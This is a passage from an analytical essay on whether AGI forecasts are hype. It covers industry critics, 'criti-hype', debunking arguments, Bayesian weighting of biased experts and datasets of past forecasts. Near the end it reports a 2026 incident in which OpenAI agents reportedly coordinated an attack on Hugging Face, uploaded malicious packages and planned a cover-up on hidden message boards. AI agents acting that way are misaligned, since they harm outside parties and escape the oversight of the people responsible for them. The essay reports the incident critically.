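4. So its prediction gives outsiders little reason to expect AGI soon.

This is an argument about what outsiders can learn from a company's word, and it has no direct bearing on measurements such as METR's.

### What the companies stand to gain

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have made the best-known case that AGI forecasts are hype that serves the companies. Their 2025 book *The AI Con* sets out to expose bogus claims about AI and the people who stand to gain from them. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) calls AGI a vague name for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and a convenient way for executives to avoid accountability while they collect billions from investors and the public.

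Hanna and Bender's essay opens with a press conference on January 21, 2025, at which President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. Masayoshi Son, who runs the investment company SoftBank, said there that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Hanna and Bender also think that promises of AGI helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed. They advise anyone who hears about the promise or threat of AGI to ask which social or political problems the speaker wants to hide.

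The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, makes a more economic argument in *The AGI Mythology* (2025). It argues that the leading companies improve their models mainly by adding data and computing power, which only a few firms can afford. The companies therefore need investors to believe that AGI is coming, so that they keep paying for ever larger data centers. The institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because its promised benefits can outweigh any present drawback. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has dismissed worries about data center emissions, for example, by saying that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change.

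James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, focuses on political power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), he observes that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are also building it, and he calls their statements "politics masked as predictions". He argues that by warning of a catastrophe, they present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and concentrated authority. Meanwhile, he says, legislators neglect people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance.

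His own example of the neglect fits poorly with the claim about little regulation. He reports that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its strongest obligations on the makers of the largest models, who had to share technical information with the government and show that their models stayed within safety limits. Talk of catastrophe may well have drawn attention away from warehouse workers, but it also led to rules that the companies would otherwise have escaped.

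### How uncertainty keeps hype going

Hype about a new product usually fades when the product disappoints. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) tries to explain why hype about AGI has lasted. The paper defines "deep hype" as long-term overpromising about the transformation of civilization, with promises that rest on so many uncertainties that almost nobody can check them now.

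It lists nine such uncertainties. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics. Each gives promoters some leeway. If nobody agrees on what AGI is, no result clearly counts as a failure. If its uses are undecided, investors with different hopes can all back it. Insulin has one use, and a version that failed at it would have trouble recovering, whereas a company working on something vaguer can announce a new purpose. An uncertain date lets promoters describe AGI as close enough to be urgent but too far away for anyone to hold them to it yet.

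These gaps are filled by what Belsunces Gonçalves calls "sociotechnical fictions", scenarios, metaphors and prototypes that people take for factual knowledge because they come from scientists and engineers. The fictions attract venture capital, which makes them look more credible and so attracts more investment. Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) similarly describes hype as a structural part of an economy dominated by venture capital, rather than a by-product.

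The charge that AGI forecasts are hype that serves the companies is plausible for the grandest promises. Hassabis said in 2025 that if AGI solves certain basic problems, people will travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy, which no investor alive today will be able to check. The charge fits dated forecasts less well. Anyone who gave AGI even odds by 2028 will soon look better or worse informed, as long as they defined AGI.

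The paper also states that AGI works as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", but elsewhere it more accurately describes feasibility as a matter of strong controversy. If AGI were known to be infeasible, every forecast of it would be hype, and nobody would need a theory of uncertainty to explain why. If the question is open, the theory explains equally well how a true or a false forecast could persist.

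The paper's claim that shifting timelines "often reflect funding cycles" can be tested. A researcher could collect dated forecasts by company heads, check whether their timelines shorten before each fundraising round, and compare them with outsiders' forecasts from the same months. Belsunces Gonçalves lists a handful of statements but doesn't make this comparison. One case fits the claim. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and in April the company raised up to $40 billion, then the largest private technology funding round ever.

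Shane Legg's forecasts, which begin the same list, fit the hype explanation badly. In 2011 he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, which is close to his forecast of November 2026. His date barely moved even though DeepMind went from a start-up in need of investors to a division of Google in between. The paper also gets the order of two events wrong, which matters in an argument about timing. It places an open letter of March 22, 2023, calling for a pause in AI training, six days after a Senate hearing, but the hearing took place eight weeks after the letter.

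### Lying, bias and usefulness

People who call AGI forecasts hype may mean that the forecasters don't believe them, that the forecasters believe them partly because they profit from doing so, or just that the forecasts are good for business. Each claim needs different evidence. Critics often prove only that the forecasts are good for business, then write as if they had proved that the forecasters don't believe them.

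The easiest part to show is that the forecasts are useful to the companies, because this doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. The funding is publicly recorded, and companies can receive it even when the promise is false. The AI Now Institute recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on general advances in AI, partly out of fear of Japan. The program failed even on its own terms. But a useful forecast can also be true. A roofer profits from telling a homeowner that the roof will soon leak, but the roofer may be right, so it makes sense for the homeowner to have someone else inspect it.

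Lying is much harder to show. A critic would need private messages that contradict the public forecast, or spending that makes sense only if the forecast is false. Hanna and Bender offer neither, and some of their evidence counts against the charge of lying. Son, for example, said AGI was coming very soon, and less than three months later SoftBank led OpenAI's $40 billion round. An investor who already owns a stake has reason to talk up its value, but it would be strange for him to put so much money into a prospect he privately thought remote.

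Bias lies between the two, and is probably the most important possibility. People who work at a company can sincerely come to believe what is good for it. A consistent difference between the forecasts of people with a commercial stake and those of equally informed people without one would be evidence of this. The AI Now Institute cites a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of nearly 500 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This contrasts sharply with what company heads were telling investors. But the survey question was about a method, not a date, and company heads know about models that outsiders haven't seen.

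Some forecasts of early AGI come from people with no commercial stake. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project sells no AI models, thinks it more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. One forecaster can't settle whether such forecasts are hype, and a nonprofit that warns about AI also has donors and a reputation to consider.

Critics often cite a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which the companies would treat AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender take this as evidence that definitions of AGI suit the financial arrangements of those who offer them, and in this case they are clearly right. A company could pass the threshold with a very profitable system that was not general, or build a general one and miss the threshold because competitors had driven down the price. A forecast of "AGI"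 in this sense is a forecast of profit and does not belong in a list of forecasts about machine abilities.

But the contract is weaker evidence of hype than it looks. It was private until somebody leaked it, so it can't have been written to impress the public. Its threshold is also exact and very high. A company that wanted to declare AGI as early and as often as possible would have preferred the vaguer wording of OpenAI's charter, which refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work".

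### Do warnings advertise the product?

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press.

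Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%. That estimate implies at least a 10% chance that AI powerful enough to do so will exist by 2036, so a person could share it and still think such AI will probably arrive later.

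If executives fear more than they say, they are understating their beliefs, whereas the charge of lying predicts that they exaggerate. But this part of Coxon's statement is hearsay, and he may not have known Anthropic's leaders well. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, cites a report that he had worked at the company for only about six weeks. She calls apocalyptic statements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation.

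In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour explains how a warning could work as an advertisement. He borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A machine that could destroy humanity must be extremely powerful, and investors want to own machines like that. The danger also gives well-meaning people a reason to build it, because if they don't, somebody worse will. The AI Now Institute adds that fear of AI in Chinese hands encourages the US government to help American companies stay ahead.

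Coxon's description of Anthropic supports Seymour's point about well-meaning people. He says its staff understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly. Coxon, however, sees this as a reason to stop, and suggests that preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving models. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the posts by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the threat of a pause seems unlikely to have helped them do so.

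A critic can answer that companies like rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. That may be true of licenses and audits, but a ban on improving models would stop the product investors were paying for. Coxon may also have helped the companies without meaning to, and without anyone running a campaign. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks the posts spread because "fear sells" and because a year of startling AI news had prepared the public, and that Coxon had no idea what was coming.

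Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, so his "sales pitch" must describe the effect of their words, not their purpose. That effect is real, but the theory has become very flexible. If cheerful forecasts, frightening forecasts and resignations all count as advertising, no statement from inside a company could count against the theory. Heaven complained that belief in AGI is flexible in the same way. To make the theory of criti-hype testable, its proponents have to name something a worried insider could say or do that would not be good for business, and asking the government to halt the business seems a fair candidate.

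In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball is dismayed that journalists asked so little about where these claims come from. They assumed that the people making the technology must know best, although training language models doesn't make anyone an expert on human extinction. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines and promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand.

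Ball says the real counterargument concerns the framing, not the numbers or probabilities. That is a good reason to interview other experts, but it gives a reader who wants to know when AGI will arrive no alternative to Hubinger's number.

### True believers or swindlers?

Critics who call AGI a faith seem to contradict those who call it a con, since people running a con don't believe their own claims. Hanna and Bender use both descriptions. They report that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used to lead chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office, and in the next sentence they bring up the $100 billion contract. But chanting with colleagues would do little to deceive investors, so if the chants are evidence of anything, it is that Sutskever was sincere.

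Sincere belief and hype can exist in the same industry, since a researcher may be sincere while the person raising money from her work is not. One person can also combine them. He may be convinced that AGI is coming and still name an earlier date than he believes, or hide a disappointing result, because he thinks the cause justifies it. Ball suggests a third possibility, that the industry's leaders promoted a myth about their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it.

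However, a person can't be lying about a forecast and sincerely believe it at the same time, so evidence for one charge weakens the other. Investors can sue a forecaster who swindles them and should ignore what he says, whereas a sincere forecaster may have good reasons, bad reasons or none, and the way to find out is to ask.

### From suspicion to dismissal

In February 2026 the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans argued in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that many American left-wing intellectuals had gone from distrusting AI companies to dismissing their technology. He found The Nation, The New Republic, the New York Review of Books and N+1 all describing language models as machines that merely predict or rearrange words. He traced this view largely to Bender, who holds that a system trained only on the form of language cannot in principle learn meaning.

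Kagan-Kans goes on to argue that critics who see AI as only autocomplete have to explain why people have invested trillions in it, and that they explain it as trickery. He quotes Bender and Hanna's description of AI as "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". He responds that the revenues of AI companies were growing five- to tenfold a year and that consumers had taken up ChatGPT faster than any earlier technology. Most consumers have no shares to promote, so this growth is good evidence that AI is useful to them. It is much weaker evidence about AGI, since a product can be useful without ever becoming generally intelligent.

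He agrees with much of what the critics say. The technology industry had spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrency, as the left-wing writer Matt Bruenig reminded him, and people reasonably wonder why executives would build something they say might destroy the world. But he disputes the step from "these people have suspicious motives" to "the technology doesn't work".

Kagan-Kans also finds it incoherent to think both that bosses are out to replace workers and that AI can't do the work, but this argument is less convincing. The writer Cory Doctorow, whom he criticizes, claims that employers are firing productive people and installing AI that does the job badly. That claim may be false, but it is coherent, because employers can do this if a salesman has persuaded them that it will save money.

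Suspicion can also lead to wrong forecasts. In the fall of 2025, the magazine N+1 predicted that the pace of improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". Within weeks, three companies released much stronger models, and METR's 2026 measurements show the pace increasing.

Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers technology and labor, replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed to polls showing that Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, to successful campaigns against data centers, and to the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly to stop executives from using AI to undermine their jobs. Those strikers didn't ignore the technology. But public opinion can't show whether a description of the technology is correct, so most of Merchant's evidence answers a charge of political failure rather than the charge of misunderstanding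 AI. He also wondered whether his opponents were trying to change the terms of the debate, which applies the argument from interest to people who criticize AI's critics.

Merchant doesn't think AI is fake. In a Carnegie Endowment conversation, he said he would "definitely not go so far" as to call it useless, and that few people dispute its ability to write code. According to Aftermath, he thinks most talk about AI serves as advertising. These views are compatible, because companies also advertise products that work.

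Other critics of the industry have sided at least partly with Kagan-Kans. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, calls Merchant's rebuttal persuasive but mostly agrees that the left risks losing the argument. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, find it "dangerously inadequate" to call AI hype, a con or a bubble. They worry about an unfolding jobs crisis and about officials who revoke visas because an AI tool flagged what somebody said, and they think people who regard AI as a hoax are badly placed to fight either.

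Kagan-Kans quoted an earlier article in The Nation that compared what AI knows to what a calculator knows about 2 plus 3. By September 2026 the magazine had changed its emphasis. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, David Futrelle (2026) urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. He treated Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings as sincere but relied at least as much on a series of incidents that summer. In the largest, some 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face and planned a cover-up on message boards they had secretly built.

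These incidents are hard to explain as advertising, because a company using danger to promote its AI would be unlikely to play that danger down. Futrelle reports that the attack was much bigger than anyone had suspected from OpenAI's first account, and that when researchers caught the company's agents uploading malicious packages to a widely used code library, OpenAI insisted that the agents' actions were "benign". Futrelle also notes that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence, so the attack is better evidence that companies can't control their existing AI than that AGI is close.

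## Does the origin of a belief bear on its truth?

Kagan-Kans objected to critics who inferred from AI companies' suspicious motives that their technology doesn't work. Philosophers have long treated this kind of inference as a mistake. But most also accept that learning where a belief came from can be a good reason to give it up, and they have tried to work out when.

### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

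The early Greek philosopher Xenophanes complained that people imagine gods with human bodies, voices and clothes. If horses and cattle could paint, he said, they would paint gods that looked like horses and cattle. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, grants that this feels damaging to Greek theology, but the gods might still happen to look like people. Concluding that the theology is false because of its origin would commit the genetic fallacy, a term she credits to a 1934 book by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. She allows for odd cases in which an origin does settle whether a belief is true, such as a belief that came from an all-knowing god who never lies.

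In an essay of the 1940s, C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, mocked a related habit that he called Bulverism. He invented a boy named Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father insist that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh, you say that because you are a man." The boy concludes that he will never need to refute anybody, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and then explain the error (A Pilgrim in Narnia, *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, 2017). Bulverism differs slightly from the genetic fallacy, in which a person infers the error from the belief's origin instead of assuming it.

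Lewis was thinking mainly of Freudians and Marxists. Carson (1984), in *Evading The Issue*, repeats his two examples. A Freudian says that people admire Elizabeth I because they have a mother complex, and a Marxist says that people favor economic freedom because they belong to the class that profits from it. Neither has considered whether Elizabeth was a great queen or whether economic freedom is good. The habit is hard to avoid, and Carson himself has to deny that he is doing the same when he traces the ideas of Marx and Freud to their naturalism. He says he must find their premises to test them, which is fair as long as he then tests them.

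Lewis's remedy was to check whether a belief is wrong before explaining why someone holds it. Suppose a man calculates from his accounts that he has a large balance at the bank. Somebody who suspects wishful thinking can find out only by checking the sum. The man's wishes matter only if the arithmetic is wrong, in which case they may help to explain the mistake. Kahn followed this order with Musk's prediction about money, since he looked for a reason before deciding that Musk was preaching. A critic who calls METR's chart a prophecy without looking at the tasks behind it has the order backwards.

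### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science usually make the point with a distinction from Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938). His example is a sociologist who reports that astronomers build telescopes to watch the stars, that they are often musical, and that most belong to the bourgeoisie. Only the part about telescopes concerns the content of astronomy.

Reichenbach thought that real thinking is too vague and jumpy to be judged by the rules of logic, and that philosophers should instead judge a "rational reconstruction" of it, roughly like the cleaned-up proof a mathematician publishes. How somebody arrived at a theory belongs to what he called the context of discovery, and the reasons for accepting it belong to the context of justification. The distinction was older, but according to Richardson, in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, Reichenbach's book did much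 to make it standard.

Reichenbach drew the distinction in a book he wrote in exile in Istanbul, after the University of Berlin dismissed him in 1933. Srinivasan reports that he seems to have wanted an answer to the Nazis, who condemned theories, including his, for their "Jewish origin". She adds that if he was right about the distinction, this history has no philosophical interest.

Farrell observes that Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky developed their ideas long before large language models existed. On Reichenbach's view, this observation belongs to the context of discovery, while METR's time horizons and the objections to them belong to the context of justification. Forecasters give essentially this reply to cultural critics, and it is a good reply for anyone who can examine the reasons directly.

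### When origins do matter

The man in Lewis's story has accounts that other people can check. If he keeps them locked in a drawer, his neighbor has only his word for the balance, so it matters whether he tends to believe what he wants to be true.

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the form that a legitimate argument from origins takes:

1. Some process X explains why a person believes that *p*.
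2. X is "off track", meaning that it doesn't track the truth about *p*.
3. Therefore the person's belief that *p* is unjustified.

A debunking argument works only if the belief came from a process that would have produced it regardless of the facts. Choosing beliefs by flipping a coin would be a clear case, but more often the process is self-interest or vanity. Kahane mentions a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would admire him just as much if he did the opposite, so her admiration gives other people no information about him.

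Showing that a belief's origin discredits it is much harder than showing that the origin is unflattering. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Kahane's main example is a medical theory that Karl Marx got his ideas about alienation from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease gave Marx the idea, he might have later found good reasons for it and kept believing it because of them. Anyone who uses the disease to discredit the idea has to rule this out, perhaps by showing that the disease also determined which reasons Marx found convincing.

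Likewise, a forecaster may have become interested in AGI because of a novel she read at fifteen. To debunk her forecast, a critic would have to show that she would give the same date today even if time horizons had stopped growing in 2024. Histories of transhumanism or apocalyptic religion don't show this about any particular forecaster, though they may give a reason to investigate it.

Debunking has the most force where people have run out of reasons and rely on intuition. Kahane is writing about ethics, where some beliefs rest only on intuition, but forecasts contain intuitions too. METR can measure how quickly time horizons double, but a forecaster who says that being able to complete a year-long software project is close enough to general intelligence is relying largely on judgment. A critic who shows that people in San Francisco make that judgment because their friends do has weakened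 the case for equating the two, but not the evidence for the measured trend.

Kahane also warns that debunking arguments can show that somebody isn't justified in believing *p*, but not that *p* is false, and that there may be an equally good debunking argument against people who believe the opposite.

Srinivasan doubts that debunking arguments achieve even this much. She calls a process "alethically indifferent" if there is no independent reason to think it tends to produce true beliefs. She thinks nobody has found a good argument from this indifference to the conclusion that the believer lacks knowledge, and she counts the philosopher Roger White among those who agree.

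One of her objections is that neither a believer nor her critic can describe in neutral terms how the belief was formed. Suppose a critic says that she is a feminist only because of her left-wing education, and that a different education would have given her different beliefs. She can reply that she formed her beliefs by reflecting on women's experiences, which is a better method than absorbing what teachers say. The critic will say that she is assuming feminism is true in order to defend it. But when he calls her method indoctrination, he is assuming that feminism is false, or at least that she doesn't know it to be true.

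She also objects that the critic's argument may defeat itself. The best version of the argument relies on the principle that people know something only if their method couldn't easily have led them to a false belief. Philosophers who trained at Oxford in recent years are much more likely than others to accept that principle, so if a contingent history undermines feminism, it undermines the principle too.

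Both objections are weaker when the belief is a forecast. If a critic says that a forecaster simply agrees with his colleagues, and the forecaster says that he extends a measured trend, they can settle this without first agreeing about AGI. They can check how well each description fits his past forecasts and whether those forecasts came true. In January 2026 Cotra gave a range for the time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year, and measurements can show whether she was right. Nobody can test a moral belief this way. But forecasts about next year's models only partly test forecasts about AGI, since a method may work well over one year and badly over ten.

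### True beliefs have social causes too

Many cultural critics write as if a belief's social causes were a sign that it is wrong. Sociologists of science once assumed something similar and gave social explanations only for failed theories such as phrenology. In the 1970s David Bloor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, proposed the strong programme. Modern Intellectual History (2015) lists its principles. A sociologist should look for the causes that make beliefs spread, should not try to sort the true beliefs from the false ones, and should explain both by the same kinds of causes (the symmetry principle). Bloor also wanted sociologists to apply these principles to sociology itself.

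In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007), Bloor said that symmetry means "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs, and that the principle would make no sense if there were no difference between them. Many readers took him to mean that all beliefs are equally good, which he called a fantasy of his critics. He also rejected as "completely indefensible" the reading that evidence has no influence on what scientists conclude.

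If Bloor is right, a critic can't discredit a forecast merely by showing that it has social causes, because correct forecasts have them too. For example, a physicist's belief in relativity depends on the universities that taught her and the agencies that paid for her training. A belief's credibility depends on whether evidence was also among its causes, and whether different evidence would have changed it. Lewis, who had little else in common with Bloor, also held that all beliefs have causes, and regarded a reason as a special kind of cause.

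Anyone who traces early AGI dates to the Book of Revelation should also ask why other people expect AGI late or never. Some scholars may have built careers on the idea that machines can't understand language. Some people may remember the technology industry's promises about cryptocurrency, and many probably just expect the next decade to resemble the last. These are guesses, and anyone who used them to debunk skepticism would have to meet Kahane's conditions, just as critics of the forecasters must.

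Forecasters can be Bulverists too. A forecaster who only tells a skeptic that she is in denial has not defended a date. N+1's prediction that progress would stall may have come partly from its writers' dislike of the industry, but it was wrong because progress sped up. If progress had slowed, the same dislike would have led them to a correct prediction.

When each side can plausibly explain away the other's beliefs by their origin, a listener may reasonably give less weight to both sides. She then has to rely on what she can check herself and what she thought before hearing from either.

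### How much is a biased expert worth?

Some arithmetic shows how far a debunking argument can move such a listener. Suppose that she gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and then hears an expert say that it is coming soon. To know how far to change her mind, she needs the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the expert's statement is if AGI will arrive within five years than if it won't. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

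odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. If the expert would say "soon" with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.3 when it is false, then hearing "soon" multiplies the odds by 3. The odds become 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

A critic now persuades her that the expert has shares to sell and would say "soon" with probability 0.85 even if it were false. The likelihood ratio drops to 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, and her probability is only about 21%. The critic has removed nearly all of the expert's influence, which returns her almost to where she began. If she drops to 5% because of the expert's shares, she is treating bad evidence for AGI as if it were evidence against it.

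To push her below 20%, the critic would have to show that the expert is *more* likely to say "soon" when AGI is far away. A company whose research had stalled, for example, might talk about AGI more often to keep its investors calm. If the probability of the expert saying "soon" were 0.6 when AGI is near and 0.9 when it isn't, hearing "soon" would lower her estimate to about 14%. But the critic would then be making a stronger claim than the usual charge of hype, which is that companies would predict AGI soon in either case.

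The listener may also need to reconsider the 20%. If she got it from years of reading the same experts, the critic's argument applies to it too. She then has to estimate what she would have believed without them, and the calculation can't produce that estimate.

She may also be unsure whether the critic is right. If she thinks the expert is as likely to be biased as not, the chance of his saying "soon" when that is false averages 0.575, and her probability is about 28%. The effect of the charge therefore depends on how well the critic supports it.

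In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) examines what counts as support for a charge of bias. Suppose that after a school music contest, the man in the next seat insists that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and then turns out to be Aksel's father. You could reasonably discount his opinion, because fathers tend to overrate their children. Doing so would be less reasonable if he were also a professional contest judge who had trained himself to avoid favoritism. Similarly, a financial stake in AI is a reason to suspect a forecaster of bias, but a critic should also ask whether anything counteracts that bias, such as the forecaster's record of accurate predictions published before the results were known.

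Ballantyne rejects a more tempting argument, in which a person reasons that because she is right, her well-informed opponent must be wrong, and bias must explain why. Anyone could use this argument to dismiss everyone who disagreed with them. It is close to Bulverism, and psychologists have found that people readily think this way. In one experiment, American and Canadian students who opposed the US president's decision to invade Iraq attributed it more to self-interest than students who supported it did. People who think AGI is far off may be too quick to see self-interest in those who think it is near, and those who think it is near are just as likely to make the same mistake about them.

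People also see bias in others much more easily than in themselves, partly because they look for their own by introspection. Ballantyne compares someone who does this to a pilot at high altitude who may be short of oxygen. Her fuel calculations will seem fine to her even if they are badly wrong, so she needs an oxygen detector. Similarly, a forecaster who introspects and finds no sign that hype has influenced him has learned very little about whether it has.

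### Evidence that doesn't depend on the expert

Now suppose the listener can check a benchmark result herself. She thinks a score this high had a 0.6 chance of appearing if AGI is less than five years away and a 0.2 chance if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is again 3. Starting from the 21% that remained after the critic's attack on the expert, she rises to about 44%. The expert's shares don't affect this step. The calculation assumes that the expert's statement and the score are separate pieces of evidence. If he said "soon" only because he had seen the score, counting both would count the score twice.

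But bias can affect a result even when everyone is honest. Ballantyne notes that a sensible juror expects a lawyer to look for experts who support her side, and may discount their testimony without thinking that any of them is biased. A company can choose among benchmarks in the same way. Suppose it ran five independent tests, each with the same 0.6 and 0.2 chances of a high score, and planned to publish one high score if it got any. The chance of at least one high score is about 0.99 if AGI is near and 0.67 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5, and the listener's probability that AGI is near rises from 21% to only about 28%, even though the published score is accurate.

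If she then learned that the other four tests had gone badly, her estimate would fall to about 5%. Suspecting selective publication makes a published success weaker evidence, but her estimate would fall well below 20% only if she learned of the failures themselves. A critic arguing for a later date therefore gains more from finding unpublished results than from exposing the motives of the people who withheld them.

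METR's chart is less prone to this problem than a company's own announcement, because METR chooses the tasks and publishes its procedure. But METR prefers tasks that a program can score, which may make AI look more generally capable than it is.

### How far can anyone avoid testimony?

A cultural critique of forecasters therefore matters to a listener to the extent that she relies on their word. Someone who had all the evidence and could assess it would have little use for the critique. But as Ballantyne observes, most of what people believe comes from others, and no one could finish checking it all.

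Even the evidence that people call checkable usually includes some testimony. ErnestScribbler recomputed METR's trend under different assumptions, but still had to trust METR's records of how long the human testers took and whether the AI agents succeeded. A programmer who uses AI every day can see how well it does her job, but not how well it does other people's jobs or what unreleased models can do.

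She can, however, choose whose statements to consider. Suppose a company head would say "soon" with probability 0.99 if AGI were near and 0.85 if it weren't. Hearing him say "soon" would raise her probability that AGI is near from 20% to only about 23%. But hearing "not soon" should lower it to below 2%, because he would rarely say that if AGI were near. People's statements are often most informative when they go against their interests, so a skeptic's report that AI has taken over most of her work deserves more attention than the same report from an investor.

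This helps less when companies withhold evidence, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's October assessment and left outsiders to rely on METR's judgment. The listener can't tell from the redactions whether the hidden evidence supports an earlier or a later date. A company about to sell shares has a motive to hide weak results, but one that fears regulation has a motive to hide strong ones. Unless she has reason to think one motive is stronger, she should become less certain of the date without moving it in either direction.

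## Are published forecasts skewed by who makes them?

If optimism or self-interest makes people forecast earlier dates, those with more of either should name earlier dates than those with less. Researchers have compared groups of forecasters in this way since 2012. Their best-known result was wrong, but the corrected data give a rough idea of how many years such bias could take off a forecast.

### Ninety-five predictions

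Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. The experts often disagreed by fifty years or more.

However, the predictions did cluster, with 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions putting AI between 16 and 25 years away. A popular explanation is that this distance suits researchers, because it is close enough to make their work seem important and too far away for anyone to prove them wrong in time to hurt their careers. Armstrong and Sotala added that 15 predictions which had already failed showed much the same pattern. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a prediction made in 1960 for 2060 could not have failed by 2012, so the failed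 group leans toward short-range predictions.

A famous finding was that experts and non-experts had made nearly identical predictions. This would support a cultural critic's case, because if experts forecast just like non-experts, the experts' dates probably come from something other than knowledge of the field.

But the finding came from a misread spreadsheet. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts pointed out that the published data had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a date, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The label "expert authority" appeared 62 times, the same as the number of supposed experts. It apparently covered both experts who relied only on their own intuition and laypeople who relied on experts. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others therefore appeared in both groups, so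 the study was partly comparing people with themselves. The journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

Armstrong then counted the predictions again, grouping them by people's actual fields. The share that put AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% for AGI researchers, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the last group's predictions put it more than 75 years away. The samples are small, but the predictions of experts and laypeople no longer look alike. The 2012 paper is therefore not evidence that the experts knew no more than laypeople, though the new count doesn't show that they knew more.

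### Just in time to be saved

Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, proposed the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, naming it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. According to the law, people predict that a great technology will arrive just before they would otherwise die. If AI forecasts followed this law, that would be good evidence for the religious critique, since forecasters would be choosing dates early enough for the technology to save them.

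Published forecasts don't appear to follow the Maes-Garreau law, which says that people predict AGI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death. The law also implies that older people should predict a shorter wait, because they have less time left. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the same database, the correlation between age and predicted wait is −0.017, which is practically zero. The law fits the forecasts of 2026 even less well. Jacob Coxon, for example, was 27 when he gave his warning, and he warned of human extinction, not rescue from death.

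### Who speaks up

AI Impacts cut the database to 65 predictions, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results and repeated statements by the same person. It then worked out, for each group, the median date from which people said AI was more likely than not to exist. For statements made since 2000, the results were:

| Group | Statements | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
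| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

AGI researchers expected human-level AI 18 years earlier than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests this is because people who are already optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field, and the most optimistic of them are more likely to work on AGI. If so, their forecasts partly reflect optimism they had before they studied AI.

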